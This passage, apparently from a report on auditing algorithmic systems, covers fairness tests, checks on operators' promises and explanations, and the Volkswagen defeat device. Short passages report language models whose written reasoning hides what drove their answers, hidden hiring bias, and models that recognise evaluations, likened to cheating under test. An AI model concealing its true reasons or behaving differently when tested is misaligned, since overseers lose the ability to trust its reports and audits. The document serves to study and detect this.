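What an audit detects also depends on the measure it uses. If the staffing agency subtracted 15 points from every woman's score, the women's ranking among themselves would stay the same, so their AUC would too. An audit of AUC differences would not detect the change, even though far fewer women would score above the pass mark. Hartmann and colleagues say the approach can be extended to other measures, including gaps at a fixed threshold.

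#### Sequential auditing: stopping when the evidence is strong enough

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) saves queries by letting the auditor stop early, using a rule designed for repeated looks at the data. The auditor first chooses the largest acceptable gap between two rates, which is five percentage points in the paper's experiments. After each answer, the auditor calculates the probability of the results so far under the best-fitting pair of rates with a gap above five points, and under the best-fitting pair with a gap of five points or less.

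The auditor reports a violation once the results are at least 16 times as probable under the larger gap as under the smaller one, and compliance once they are about five times as probable under the smaller gap. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the audit is inconclusive. The researchers don't claim guaranteed error rates for these cutoffs, so they measured how the procedure performed.

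They audited small neural networks that predict from American census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table gives the results for one network design on two datasets, Adult and ACS, with 20 runs for each row. The auditor saw only the network's yes-or-no answers.

| Dataset and measure | True gap | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, fairness gap | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
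| ACS, fairness gap | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The procedure is fast when the gap is far above the tolerance but often fails to reach a verdict when the gap is close to the tolerance. Its only wrong verdicts were for a second network, which met the equal-opportunity tolerance but failed the audit in 10% of runs.

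Testing with the full budget gave the correct verdict in at least 95% of runs in every setting. For equal opportunity on Adult it was correct every time, but it could not have been wrong, because it used all 3,362 available cases and the researchers had defined the correct verdict from those same cases. The comparison in that setting is therefore unfair to the sequential method.

Using the network's raw internal scores instead of its yes-or-no answers reduced the average number of queries for the ACS fairness gap from 2,349 to 708, but did not reliably help with equal opportunity. Testing scores also measures something slightly different, because two groups can have different average scores but the same acceptance rate.

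In the interview example, this method would be inconclusive with a tolerance of five points, because the interval from 0.9 to 13.1 is compatible with both compliance and violation. A regulator therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results. If systems with such results pass, operators benefit from tight limits on queries.

### What the tests can miss

**Unrepresentative inputs.** An auditor who writes 400 CVs with steady careers will never trigger the career-break rule. AI for Humanity suggests that AI programs could generate the artificial users for large tests. This would make bigger samples easier to produce, but a language model may write tidier CVs than real applicants do, and increasing the sample size would narrow the confidence interval without correcting that bias. The auditor can check for this by comparing the invented CVs with real ones on features such as length, gaps and missing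 dates.

If the agency never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, the auditor may have to infer it, ask people or merge the records with another dataset, as O'Neill notes. Inference tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. If the auditor guesses applicants' sex from their first names and gets 10% of each group wrong, a true gap of seven points will appear as 5.6 points.

Dutch auditors have tried two ways to deal with missing demographic data. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a simple rule-based risk profile to choose which students to check for misuse of grants. Algorithm Audit, a European organisation that tests AI systems for bias, used data from the national statistics office to measure how the profile affected students with a migration background. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) instead describes a tool that needs no demographic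 data. The tool can identify a cluster of people who fare badly, but somebody still has to work out who they are and whether the law protects them.

**Small intersecting groups.** A system may treat women and migrants acceptably on average and still treat migrant women badly. But if the auditor divides 800 applicants by two sexes, four age bands and five regions of origin, each of the 40 groups will have only about 20 people. Comparing two groups of that size at the interview rates above gives a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. If the auditor tests all 40 groups at the usual 95% level, about two will look suspicious by chance. A practical solution is to choose a few combinations in advance and collect extra cases for them.

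Random testing can miss rare failures. A form with 20 yes-or-no fields has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 of them at random and finds no failures. If 0.1% of all combinations failed, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, which still allows roughly 1,000 faulty combinations. These could be common among real applicants, because the auditor sampled from all possible combinations rather than from actual applicants.

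An audit's results go out of date when the applicant pool changes or the agency retrains its network. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies what happens to an audit's conclusions when the owner later changes the model. A simple precaution is to rerun the same test CVs after every update and check a fresh sample of real decisions, because the old CVs can reveal a change in the model but not in the applicants.

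A seven-point gap among real applicants could come from biased recruiters' labels, a career-break penalty or a real difference in experience. The auditor can narrow down the cause with more tests, such as lengthening the career break on otherwise identical CVs. If the score drops, the system penalises breaks. The test won't show whether a programmer wrote that penalty or the network learned it.

### Smart Check: fair on past applications, biased in use

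In 2019 Amsterdam, which had better data than most auditors, began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished reporting by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

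The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four ways to compare the first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch citizens:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
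| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a larger share of their flags were mistakes. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also practical because it only requires checking the applications that the model flagged. The third measure also requires knowing how many unflagged applications really needed no investigation.

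By the chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. After retraining, the difference in wrong flags almost disappeared.

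Before the live pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city had an unusually good basis for this comparison because it had also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

In the 2023 pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 new applications and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

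Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 132 of the women (16.5%) and 108 of the men (13.5%). The women's rate is 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the three-point gap runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 percentage points. With these invented counts, the pilot would have been too small to establish a bias against women or to rule one out. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, came close to the second conclusion when he said that the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating.

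Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra investigations more easily than the reversal. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on this data will probably flag too many people, which the city could have corrected by raising the cutoff. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator judges it unnecessary, so if investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags against them would count as wrong.

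The choice of groups to test also mattered. The city had not tested for bias against parents, but Lighthouse Reports found that among applicants who needed no investigation, the model was more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and that reweighting by nationality had widened the difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that reweighting might leave migrant women worse off even if it helped migrants overall.

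Lighthouse Reports relied on the city for its figures because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really identify discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. The trial on past applications revealed the first model's bias before it could harm anyone, but the reversal appeared only when the city used the model on live applications.

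The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

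## Testing loyalty and explanations

A loyalty test compares a system with its operator's account of it, so the auditor needs that account in writing. If the operator has promised very little, it is hard to show that the system breaks a promise. Fairness tests don't require such an account because they compare groups of people with each other. Lighthouse Reports could therefore measure Smart Check's bias without knowing what Amsterdam had promised its residents.

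### From a public promise to a test

The auditor first collects the staffing agency's statements about its hiring program from its website, job advertisements, privacy notice and rejection letters. Each statement needs a date, since the agency may have changed the program or the statement. The auditor then turns each statement into a prediction that evidence could contradict.

| What the agency says | What the auditor can check |
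|---|---|
| "We score only experience, licences and career breaks" | Two CVs that differ only in the school get the same score |
| "Everyone with 50 points gets an interview" | The agency has never rejected anyone with 50 points or more |
| "We find the best person for the job" | Nothing, until the agency says what "best" means |

Next, the auditor writes a separate program that follows the published rules, much as Civio's app did for BOSCO. The auditor should base this program on the agency's statements rather than its code, or the program will copy any departures the code makes from those statements. If the operator has published only a criterion, such as "cheapest first", the auditor can sort the same items by that criterion and use the result as a reference ranking.

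Suppose the auditor runs 2,000 past applications through this program and gets a different decision from the agency's in 40 cases. In 22 of them, the career break lasted exactly twelve months and the published rule was unclear. In another 12, the agency's program misread a date. The other six applicants got interviews although they scored below 50 under the published rules, and all six had attended the agency's own school. Unclear wording and misread dates don't suggest bad faith, but six errors in favour of the same school need an explanation.

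Comparing scores is better than comparing decisions, if the agency has kept the scores. A secret 20-point bonus changes the decision only for graduates of the school who would otherwise score between 30 and 49. Stronger graduates would get an interview anyway, and weaker ones still would not, but all of their scores would be wrong.

An auditor who has no access to a system's past decisions has to submit invented inputs. Rottembourg says these inputs should be representative of the system's real activity, hard for the platform to recognise as fake, varied enough to reveal significant harm, and few enough not to disrupt the service.

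### Checking claims about prices

The hotel comparison site Trivago told Australians that it would help them find the cheapest rate. For each hotel, it highlighted one offer in large green type. If Trivago's claim were true, we would expect the highlighted offer to be the cheapest one listed. According to the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, Trivago's own data showed that it highlighted a more expensive offer in 66.8% of listings. In January 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers.

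Anyone with the listed prices could make this comparison, but it doesn't explain why Trivago preferred more expensive offers. Some might have included breakfast, for example. The Federal Court of Australia's appeal judgment lists the questions the expert evidence addressed, and they would be a good starting point for other audits. They include which factors influenced the choice of offer, how much weight each had, whether the algorithm filtered out some offers, and how often the highlighted offer came from the booking site that paid Trivago the most per click. The ACCC says these payments significantly affected a booking site's prominence.

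Other claims can be tested with even less data. The Korea Times (2026) reported in June that South Korea's competition regulator had fined the online retailer Coupang over advertisements that implied paying members always got lower prices. The advertised discount was available only once, through a coupon for new subscribers. The case concerned advertising, not a pricing algorithm, but an auditor could test the same claim by joining, using the coupon and checking the price of a second purchase.

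### Self-preferencing: what rankings prove and what documents add

Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own products or services over its rivals'. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its price comparison service, Google Shopping. Investigators analysed 5.2 terabytes of real search results from about 1.7 billion queries, according to the Commission's press release on the decision, *Antitrust* (2017). When Google wanted to show shopping results, it placed its own service at or near the top of the page, while even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on page four.

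These positions alone don't prove favouritism, because the rivals might have been worse. The Commission also drew on experiments in which moving the top result to third place reduced its clicks by about half, so users weren't clicking on it just because it was the most relevant. This shows that a high position is valuable, but not whether Google's service deserved it.

To establish unequal treatment, the Commission had to know how Google produced the results. Google's general search algorithms included criteria that demoted comparison sites, and Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. The General Court's *Case T-612/17* (2021), the judgment on Google's first appeal, explains that the general results came from web pages Google had crawled, while its product results came from separate algorithms and a database that sellers supplied. Someone looking only at results pages might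 suspect this difference in treatment but could not confirm it.

A 2006 internal Google document described Froogle, the company's first comparison service, as something that "simply doesn't work". That makes it harder to argue that quality alone put Google's service at the top, although Google later changed the service. The Commission's published list of its main evidence includes documents, search results, experiments, traffic data and questionnaires, but not source code. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling against Google in September 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The End of the Google Shopping Saga*.

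The 2017 decision ordered Google to use "the same processes and methods" to position its rivals' services and its own, which is hard to verify from outside. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a newer law for the largest platforms, relies more on what users can see. The Commission fined Google €460 million under this law in July 2026 for self-preferencing (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

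According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a trade-press analysis of the full decision, the Commission's test was whether Google displayed a separate service of its own in search results, whether other companies offered similar services there, and whether Google treated its own more favourably. The Commission looked at how often each service appeared, how much information and how many pictures it had, and what users could do with it. For example, Google's hotel results had an interactive map, while rival hotel sites had no comparable link to their own maps.

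An auditor could check much of this with screenshots, and the Commission didn't have to prove that rivals had lost traffic. But screenshots wouldn't show that a comparison site had to be on an internal Google list to appear in the tab for such sites.

The Google cases were about equal treatment, whereas a South Korean case against Coupang also involved a public promise. Coupang sells its own goods alongside other sellers' goods and told shoppers that its default ranking used objective criteria such as sales and user preference. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined '140 Billion+α' for Manipulating Search Rankings to Promote Own Products*, the competition regulator concluded in 2024 that three algorithms had fixed at least 64,250 of Coupang's own products at the top of search results.

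An outsider could have seen Coupang's products repeatedly ranked at the top, but popularity could also have put them there. A high position also increases sales, which can then appear to justify the position. Internal documents helped to separate these explanations. Coupang had measured a 76% rise in sales of the products that one algorithm put in the top three places, and its staff had written about raising products' rankings to improve gross profit.

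Intent was harder to prove than the ranking changes. Prosecutors charged Coupang in May 2025, alleging that it had adjusted or fixed the rankings of 51,300 products a total of 160,000 times. But The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Indicts Coupang for Manipulating PB Product Search Rankings* reports that, for some of the algorithms, prosecutors found too little evidence that Coupang had deliberately favoured only its own products, contrary to what it had told consumers.

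Coupang denies the regulator's main allegations. *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company's appeal against the fine was still under way in June 2026, and that the parties disagreed about whether rankings should reflect a platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality. An auditor can't settle that disagreement by collecting more rankings, because it depends partly on what Coupang's statement meant to shoppers.

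Bizhankook reports that South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in October 2025, in a case about the search company Naver, that self-preferencing is not illegal in principle. A platform that openly puts its own products first would also pass a loyalty test, so the result depends heavily on how the platform words its public statements.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that regulators combine technical audits with a review of company policies and interviews with staff.

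### The bouncer problem

A rejected applicant may get an explanation that sounds reasonable and fits the facts but has nothing to do with how the system made its decision. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as their white shoes.

The person at the door can check that their shoes are white and that the bouncer refused them entry. They can't check whether the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes. People who deal with a company's system over the internet are in the same position. Le Merrer and Trédan show how the company could exploit this:

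1. Make the decision using a forbidden attribute, such as age.
2. Build a second model that ignores age but gives the same answer for this particular person.
3. Send the person the real decision with an explanation of the second model.

The second step pairs each yes-or-no rule that uses only permitted inputs with the rule that always gives the opposite answer. Exactly one rule in each pair gives the required answer for this person, so half of all possible permitted rules do. A single explanation therefore can't show that the company ignored age.

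Comparing several explanations may expose the lie, for example if the bouncer lets in somebody else with white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan look for an "incoherent pair", meaning two people who are identical on every permitted input but get different answers. A system produces at least one such pair if it uses the forbidden attributes, and none otherwise. In practice, the auditor has to know all the permitted inputs and rule out random variation.

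To see how common these pairs might be, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers to predict who was a bad credit risk. They treated employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status (a single field) as forbidden attributes. They then took 50 customers and gave each one the forbidden attributes of each of the other 49 in turn, leaving everything else unchanged.

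| Attributes swapped | Predictions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

The last column gives the researchers' estimates of how many pairs a user would need to test for the chance of missing the discrimination to be less than 1%. The usual formula for independent tests gives lower numbers, about 110 pairs for all four attributes and 1,700 for sex and marital status.

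Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that detection is hard in practice. That is true for one person applying for a loan, or for an auditor whom the company blocks after a few dozen queries, but a regulator with an API could test 2,555 pairs quickly. Their experiment measured how often predictions changed, not how well users could spot false explanations. It also used ordinary credit models that nobody had designed to discriminate, and a system that rejected everyone over 60 would be much easier to catch.

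### Changing the input that an explanation names

An auditor can test an explanation by changing the input given as the reason for the decision. Suppose the agency's program secretly rejects everyone from one postcode. An applicant from that postcode has five years' experience, no forklift licence and no career break, and so scores the 50 points needed for an interview. The agency rejects the applicant and writes, "The only reason was that you have no forklift licence." The auditor submits two altered copies of the CV.

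| Change to the CV | Expected result if the letter is true | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a licence | Interview | Rejection |
| Change the postcode | Rejection | Interview |

The first result shows that the letter is wrong, and the second shows that the postcode matters. If the letter had left out the word "only" and merely said that lacking a licence counted against the applicant, a second rejection would not contradict it, because something else could still have kept the score below the pass mark. To test that claim, the auditor would need to see the score, which should rise by 20 points.

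An explanation that passes this test can still mislead. An applicant with four years' experience, a licence and a fourteen-month career break scores 45. The agency could truthfully say that another year's experience would have led to an interview, but it may prefer not to mention that the applicant would also have got one without the career break. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses this problem. Often any one of several changes would reverse a decision, so an operator can choose an explanation that omits a sensitive attribute. The auditor should therefore also change inputs left out of the explanation.

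Researchers are trying to automate some of these checks. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes AXE, a method that scores an explanation by how well the inputs listed in it predict the model's decisions. For example, if an explanation lists licence and experience as the decisive inputs, AXE would test whether applicants who are similar on those two inputs help predict the model's decision.

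*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a test on models altered so that two common explanation tools would hide their use of a discriminatory input. AXE, a method for scoring explanations, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which input mattered in these models. In a real audit, a seemingly neutral input that is closely correlated with the discriminatory one might predict the decisions just as well.

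### Do language models' stated reasons match what drives their answers?

If the staffing agency used a language model to screen CVs, the model could write a fluent explanation for every rejection. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that such explanations tend not to reflect how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning that models write out before answering mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

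The same problem appears in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which candidates to interview. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between races or sexes, in favour of Black and female candidates. Comparing the models' decisions on matched CVs revealed this bias, which was not apparent from their written reasoning.

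Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and may have different rates. An auditor can repeat both tests on a current model without seeing its weights. The results are a good reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it made a decision.

### What code, weights and decision records add

In the points system, the code can show whether an explanation is genuine. The auditor finds the part of the program that writes rejection letters and checks whether it uses the same score and deductions as the decision. If the program instead chooses from a list of acceptable reasons, or builds a second model as in the bouncer problem, the letter may not give the real reason.

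For a neural network, the code shows how the agency generates its explanations but not whether they are accurate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that an operator can make an unfair model look fair, even when all its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced after the decision and doesn't inspect the model.

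An auditor who has the weights can also change the activations to see what affects the answer. Karvonen and Marks found patterns of activations that represented race and sex, and that neutralising these patterns reduced the bias. This is direct evidence that the patterns influenced the decisions, evidence that the models' written reasoning did not provide.

Decision records let the auditor look for contradictions among real applicants. Suppose the agency has sent 1,200 people letters that give the lack of a licence as the only reason for rejection. The auditor can search the records for people who got an interview without a licence and compare their experience and career breaks with those of the 1,200. To make the same comparison, an outsider would have to persuade hundreds of applicants to share their letters and CVs.

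## Checking that the system tested is the system in use

Suppose the auditor has read the staffing agency's code, submitted the 24 test CVs and found that every score follows the published rules. That is little comfort to applicants if the agency makes its real decisions with a different program. Kroll pointed out in 2016 that releasing the code does not show that the operator used it for a given decision instead of deciding on a whim. The auditor's evidence can differ from the system in use in several ways:

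| What goes wrong | Example at the agency | How the auditor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosed code is not the code in use | The auditor's copy lacks the school bonus | The code does not reproduce some past scores |
| The test interface differs from the product | The interface skips the step that reads dates from CVs | The same CV gets different scores through the interface and the website |
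| The agency updates the model | It retrains the network halfway through the audit | Repeating the first week's tests gives new scores |
| The records are incomplete | The agency supplies only applications that reached the scoring stage | Application numbers have gaps |
| The system responds differently under test | Test CVs get milder treatment | Test CVs do better than comparable real ones |

Many of these problems have innocent causes. A small agency may not know which version of its program it was running in April. Some learned systems update themselves after every decision, and Kroll and colleagues note that any disclosure about such a system is out of date as soon as the operator makes it. They also warn that logs are ordinary files, which someone can rewrite to show events that never happened. Operators therefore often send important logs to a separate computer with restricted access.

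A system that responds differently when tested is especially hard to detect, because the auditor may have the right code, the right interface and complete records. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example.

### Volkswagen: clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

Regulators used to test cars' emissions mainly in laboratories, where a car drives on rollers and follows a standard, public pattern of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California, for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified two of them as Volkswagens.

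The table shows their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of pollutants. The American limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Laboratory | Road, compared with the limit | Road, in grams per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times | About 0.65 to 1.5 |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times | About 0.22 to 0.86 |

The laboratory tests correctly showed that both cars could meet the limit, but did not measure their emissions elsewhere. On the road, the first car emitted about 29 to 68 times as much as in the laboratory.

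Thompson and colleagues had checked several ordinary explanations for the road results. The cars' computers reported no faults. In a laboratory comparison on the second Volkswagen, the portable instruments measured 0.015 g/km and the laboratory's equipment measured 0.018, a difference far too small to explain the road results. The researchers also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have reduced emissions.

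But the road measurements could not show why the cars polluted so much. Terrain and driving style affected emissions. The third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly one. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km, but its emissions fell below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady speed.

The British, German and French governments later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. A laboratory test that is gentler than real driving can produce such a gap without any cheating.

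Questions raised by the 2014 study led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator to discover that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during a test, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The 2.0-litre models emitted up to 40 times the limit, and the 3.0-litre models up to nine times. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

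Contag, Li and colleagues then studied the software itself. For *How They Did It*, they collected 926 copies of the software that runs in cars' engine computers. Many came from Volkswagen's website for repair shops, so these were copies that Volkswagen distributed for its cars rather than copies prepared for an inspector. The researchers wrote a tool that searched for code that checks whether an official test is under way, and found a potential cheating device in 406 copies.

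They also checked what this code did to one emission control, which feeds exhaust gas back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides. The code could alter this control in at least 268 of the 406 copies, and the settings made it do so in 247 of those.

The settings mattered because a supplier, Bosch, appears to have written the code, while the carmakers enabled it for their own models. In six copies for a Volkswagen pickup from April 2013, the check was present but switched off. Someone who read the code without the settings could not have told which cars had the check switched on. The check's name would not have revealed its purpose either, because Bosch's documents called it an "acoustic condition", which suggests it concerned engine noise.

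The search tool recognised only Volkswagen's type of device, so the other 520 copies may have contained other types. Contag and colleagues read the documents and software for a Fiat model and found a different device that their tool was not designed to detect. Fiat's parent company had denied that its diesel cars could detect laboratory tests.

The cars used the same software in the laboratory and on the road. An auditor who only checked that the tested version matched the version on sale would have found no discrepancy. To discover the problem, someone had to compare the cars' behaviour in both places or examine the software.

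Language models can also recognise some tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance.

### Recording versions and rebuilding the program

The first safeguard is to record exactly what the auditor examined, including the code, settings, dependencies, weights and dates. A label such as "version 3.2" isn't enough, because someone can change a file without changing its label. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, is more reliable. If the agency changes the pass mark from 50 to 45, the settings file's hash changes too.

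If the agency stores these hashes with every decision, the auditor can see which decisions the audit covers. Suppose 1,400 of last year's 2,000 decisions have the hashes of the version the auditor examined, and 600 have different ones. The auditor's findings apply to the 1,400, and someone needs to find out what changed for the other 600.

The agency records the hashes itself, so it could record the wrong ones. To check, the auditor can copy the installed program directly from the agency's server on an unannounced day and compare its hash with the recorded one.

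The second safeguard is to rebuild the program from the disclosed code. Programmers often translate source code into a form that a computer can run, a step called building. The auditor can repeat this step with the same tools and versions, then compare the hash of the result with the hash of the copy from the server. If the hashes match, the auditor has read the code that the agency installed. If they don't, the cause may be harmless, such as a tool that inserts the date of each build. Programmers can remove these differences so that the same code always produces the same file, called a reproducible build.

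Kroll and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which a trusted authority checks a program and signs a statement containing its hash. Users can then confirm that their copy matches the one the authority checked. This works for software on a person's own phone or computer, but someone who applies for a job through a website sees only the answer and has no copy to check.

Rebuilding is less useful for a neural network, because retraining rarely produces identical weights. The auditor can instead take the weights file from the server and run it on recorded inputs. The scores should match the recorded ones, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers.

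### Comparing test answers with real decisions

An auditor who has only a test interface can compare its answers with decisions that real people received. The auditor asks a random sample of applicants for their CVs and decision letters, submits the same CVs through the interface and looks for differences. If the interface would give a different answer in 2% of cases, a sample of 150 applicants has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case, because 0.98^150 ≈ 0.05. The sample could still miss a difference that affects only graduates of one small school.

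A mismatch does not prove that the agency supplied a false interface. The agency may have updated the program since the decision, or the program's answer may depend on the date. The auditor therefore needs to know when the agency made each decision and which version it used.

The applicants' letters can also show whether the agency's records are complete. If 100 applicants supply letters and the records contain only 94 of those decisions, the auditor shouldn't calculate a fairness gap from the records until the agency has explained why the other six are missing.

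Unannounced queries allow the same comparison that exposed Volkswagen. The agency may know that an audit will happen this year, but not when or which applications belong to it. The auditor submits realistic CVs through the public application page, then equivalent ones through the test interface. If the agency invites 60 of 200 candidates through the test interface and 44 of 200 through the public page, something differs between the two.

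In these tests, an invented candidate could take an interview place from a real applicant, so the auditor should withdraw successful applications quickly. A website's terms may forbid false applications, and a private auditor may need the agency's general consent in advance.

Regulators can announce that they will make surprise checks without revealing the details. On 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA said it would add screening for such software, which it calls "defeat devices", to its oversight of carmakers.

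### Pooling answers among auditors

One auditor may have too few realistic inputs, and a burst of queries from a single account is easy to recognise. Several organisations could instead query the system with inputs from their own work and combine the results. In October 2026, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, proposed a method for this called Auditopus. It works in rounds:

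1. Each auditor sends the model 300 queries from its own collection.
2. It counts the queries about each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive answer.
3. It shares its running totals with a few other auditors, who pass them on. It keeps the queries private, since they may contain medical records or job applications.
4. Each auditor adds up everyone's counts and calculates the fairness gap.

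Adding the counts is better than averaging each auditor's gap. Suppose one job centre submits CVs from 90 men and 10 women, and the system invites half of each. Another submits CVs from 10 men and 90 women, and the system invites a fifth of each. Both centres measure a gap of zero, but across the two centres the system invited 47 of 100 men and 23 of 100 women, a gap of 24 percentage points.

Sharing counts creates a new risk, because an auditor secretly working for the model's provider could report false counts. In a simpler scheme, where each auditor shares counts once, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make a 23-point gap look acceptable.

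Auditopus guards against this by comparing each auditor's new counts with that auditor's own earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same collection, so its counts should vary only by chance. Auditopus checks the mix of the two groups and each group's rate of positive answers, and takes the largest deviation, *S*, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8. It then multiplies the new counts by this weight:

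weight = 1 ÷ (1 + *S*)²

Counts that match the auditor's history exactly get full weight. Counts one standard deviation away get a quarter of that weight, and counts eight or more away get 1/81. Honest auditors with unusual clients keep their influence because Auditopus doesn't compare them with anyone else.

Biswas and colleagues tested this on two open language models. Llama 3.1 8B inferred people's occupations from short biographies, and Qwen2.5 7B judged whether online comments were toxic. Each audit had 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. The researchers allowed a gap of up to five percentage points. Every model exceeded it, so any audit that passed a model was wrong. The table shows how often audits wrongly passed a model without a defence, with a standard defence that uses the median of the auditors' rates, and with Auditopus.

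| Task | True gap | No defence | Median | Auditopus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 27.2 points | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Occupations | 14.8 points | 97% | 46% | 0% |
| Occupations | 6.3 points | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| Toxic comments | 22.8 points | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 19.0 points | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 points | 97% | 68% | 78% |

Over all three cases, unfair models passed 3% of Auditopus audits for occupations and 26% for toxic comments. Auditopus never passed a model with a large or moderate gap, even when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest. But it did worse than the median on the model in the last row, which it passed in half of the runs even when every auditor was honest. This happened because Auditopus also reduces the weight of honest auditors whose counts happen to change. That shifted the estimate by about one point on average, and the true gap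 was only one point above the limit. A regulator using the method should probably treat results this close to the limit as inconclusive.

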